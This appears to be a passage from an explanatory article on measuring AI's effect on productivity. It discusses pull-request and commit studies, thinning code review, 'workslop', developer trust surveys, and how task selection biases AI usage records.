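The researchers want to keep their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, a budget few offices could match, so an agent could seem worthwhile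 to them even if it was expensive.

### Twice the code, but not twice the software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

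AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and corrected for company-wide changes in the same month. That leaves an increase of about 1.5 times. The full effect could be between that and 2.09 times, depending on how much of the company-wide rise also came from AI.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their changes into smaller ones, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra code was worth having. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been chance. METR's programmers, who got slower with AI, also worked on old and very large projects.

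Quality didn't collapse either, as the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The number of reversals per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, though pull requests of all kinds rose by 1.8 times. Developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how much code works today but will be hard to change next year.

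*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares how much code developers write with how much software they release and how much people use it. The study has data on more than 100,000 developers who use the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers measured coding in commits, the sets of changes programmers save as they work. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Yet developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, as MIT Sloan reports. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

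| What researchers counted | Change with AI | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | Up 180% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Merged or proposed changes per developer | Up about 50% to 109% | He and colleagues |
| Releases | Up 30% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Total use of apps | No increase | Demirer and colleagues |

The two studies are compatible. The count in the study by He stops when a change enters the company's code, and someone still has to decide what to build, test it with customers and release it. The company in that study was also close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Total app use is a harsh test because people have limited time for apps, and a better app may replace an older one without adding to total use.

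Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI effort substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights for simplicity, this gives an output of

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the work that AI speeds up and *H* is the work that people still do, both starting at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8, as commits did, and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. If *A* becomes infinite, output rises by 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows why a much faster coding agent might hardly change how much software a team releases.

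### When the reader does the work

At He's company, much of the remaining human work was review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Because there were so many more pull requests, people still commented on roughly two thirds more of them than before, but the number merged or closed without any human review grew about ninefold.

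A developer who uses AI to write a change saves time, but either a colleague spends more time on it or nobody reads it. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. The target counted only merged pull requests, so neither the extra time nor the lack of review lowered the score.

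In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it write review comments that they then handled themselves, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. AI comments give reviewers more text to check, and 89% checked whether those on the changes they were reviewing were valid.

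Prose written with a model can also take readers more time than it saves the writer. People call AI-written material "workslop" if it looks finished but a colleague has to work out what it means or redo it. Suppose a manager writes a memo in 12 minutes with a model instead of 60 without one, and sends it to 15 people. If each of them needs four extra minutes to find the point, she saves 48 minutes and her colleagues lose 60. Ten more minutes of editing might cut the extra reading to one minute each, which would save the office 23 minutes overall. With 15 readers, a minute of editing saves time overall if it saves each of them more than four seconds.

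The manager has little reason to do that editing, because she would spend ten minutes of her own time to save other people's reading time. The logs would also be misleading, because they would show her short conversation with the model, which ended happily, but not the 15 readers.

Errors in a model's work can also waste the time of readers outside the office. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Anyone who had started on one of the three had spent the day checking an argument that was then withdrawn. Many of the other proofs have formal versions that spare readers most of that checking, but memos have no equivalent.

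In surveys, the people who deal with the output can at least give their opinion of it. The investor Tunguz cites one by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them. Two thirds complained of code that was "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took longer than writing it by hand. Stack Overflow competes with chatbots for programmers' questions, so it isn't a neutral sponsor.

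The wording of the questions makes these answers hard to convert into hours saved or lost. A developer can agree that AI code is often almost right and still save time, if fixing it usually takes five minutes and occasionally an afternoon. People are also poor judges of their own speed, as METR's programmers showed. If a survey asks whether people received any workslop last month, someone who received one bad memo and someone who received 20 would both answer yes. Both would also have to guess whether a model wrote what they received, and they may blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing.

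### People choose what to hand over

The biggest problem with usage records is that people hand over the tasks they expect to go well. In reporting its own figures, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. If agents succeeded on 80% of clearly specified tasks and 20% of vague ones, increasing the share of clearly specified tasks from 5% to 43% would raise overall success from 23% to 46%. OpenAI reported the same rise for tasks of two to four hours, but in this example the agents haven't improved at all. A shift that large seems unlikely, and tests with fixed tasks also show rapid improvement, but a smaller shift could account for part of the rise.

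People's choice of tasks can also hide progress, because they give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI's September report, for example, describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year. The success rate could therefore stay flat even as the agents become much more capable.

Some of the tasks would not have been done at all without a model. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive chart that she would not have spent a day building herself. Counting that day as time saved overstates the benefit, though the chart may still be useful enough that it should count for something. The same problem arises with the extra pull requests at He's company, some of which may have fixed small annoyances that nobody had found time for.

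Records of use also leave out the tasks people have stopped giving to models. Suppose the bookkeeper gives a model her ledger once, finds the result full of mistakes and never tries that again, but over the following year has it polish 99 emails, all successfully. Her log shows a 99% success rate across 100 tasks, although the model failed the only ledger it was given. The log won't include another ledger unless she has some reason to think a newer model would do better.
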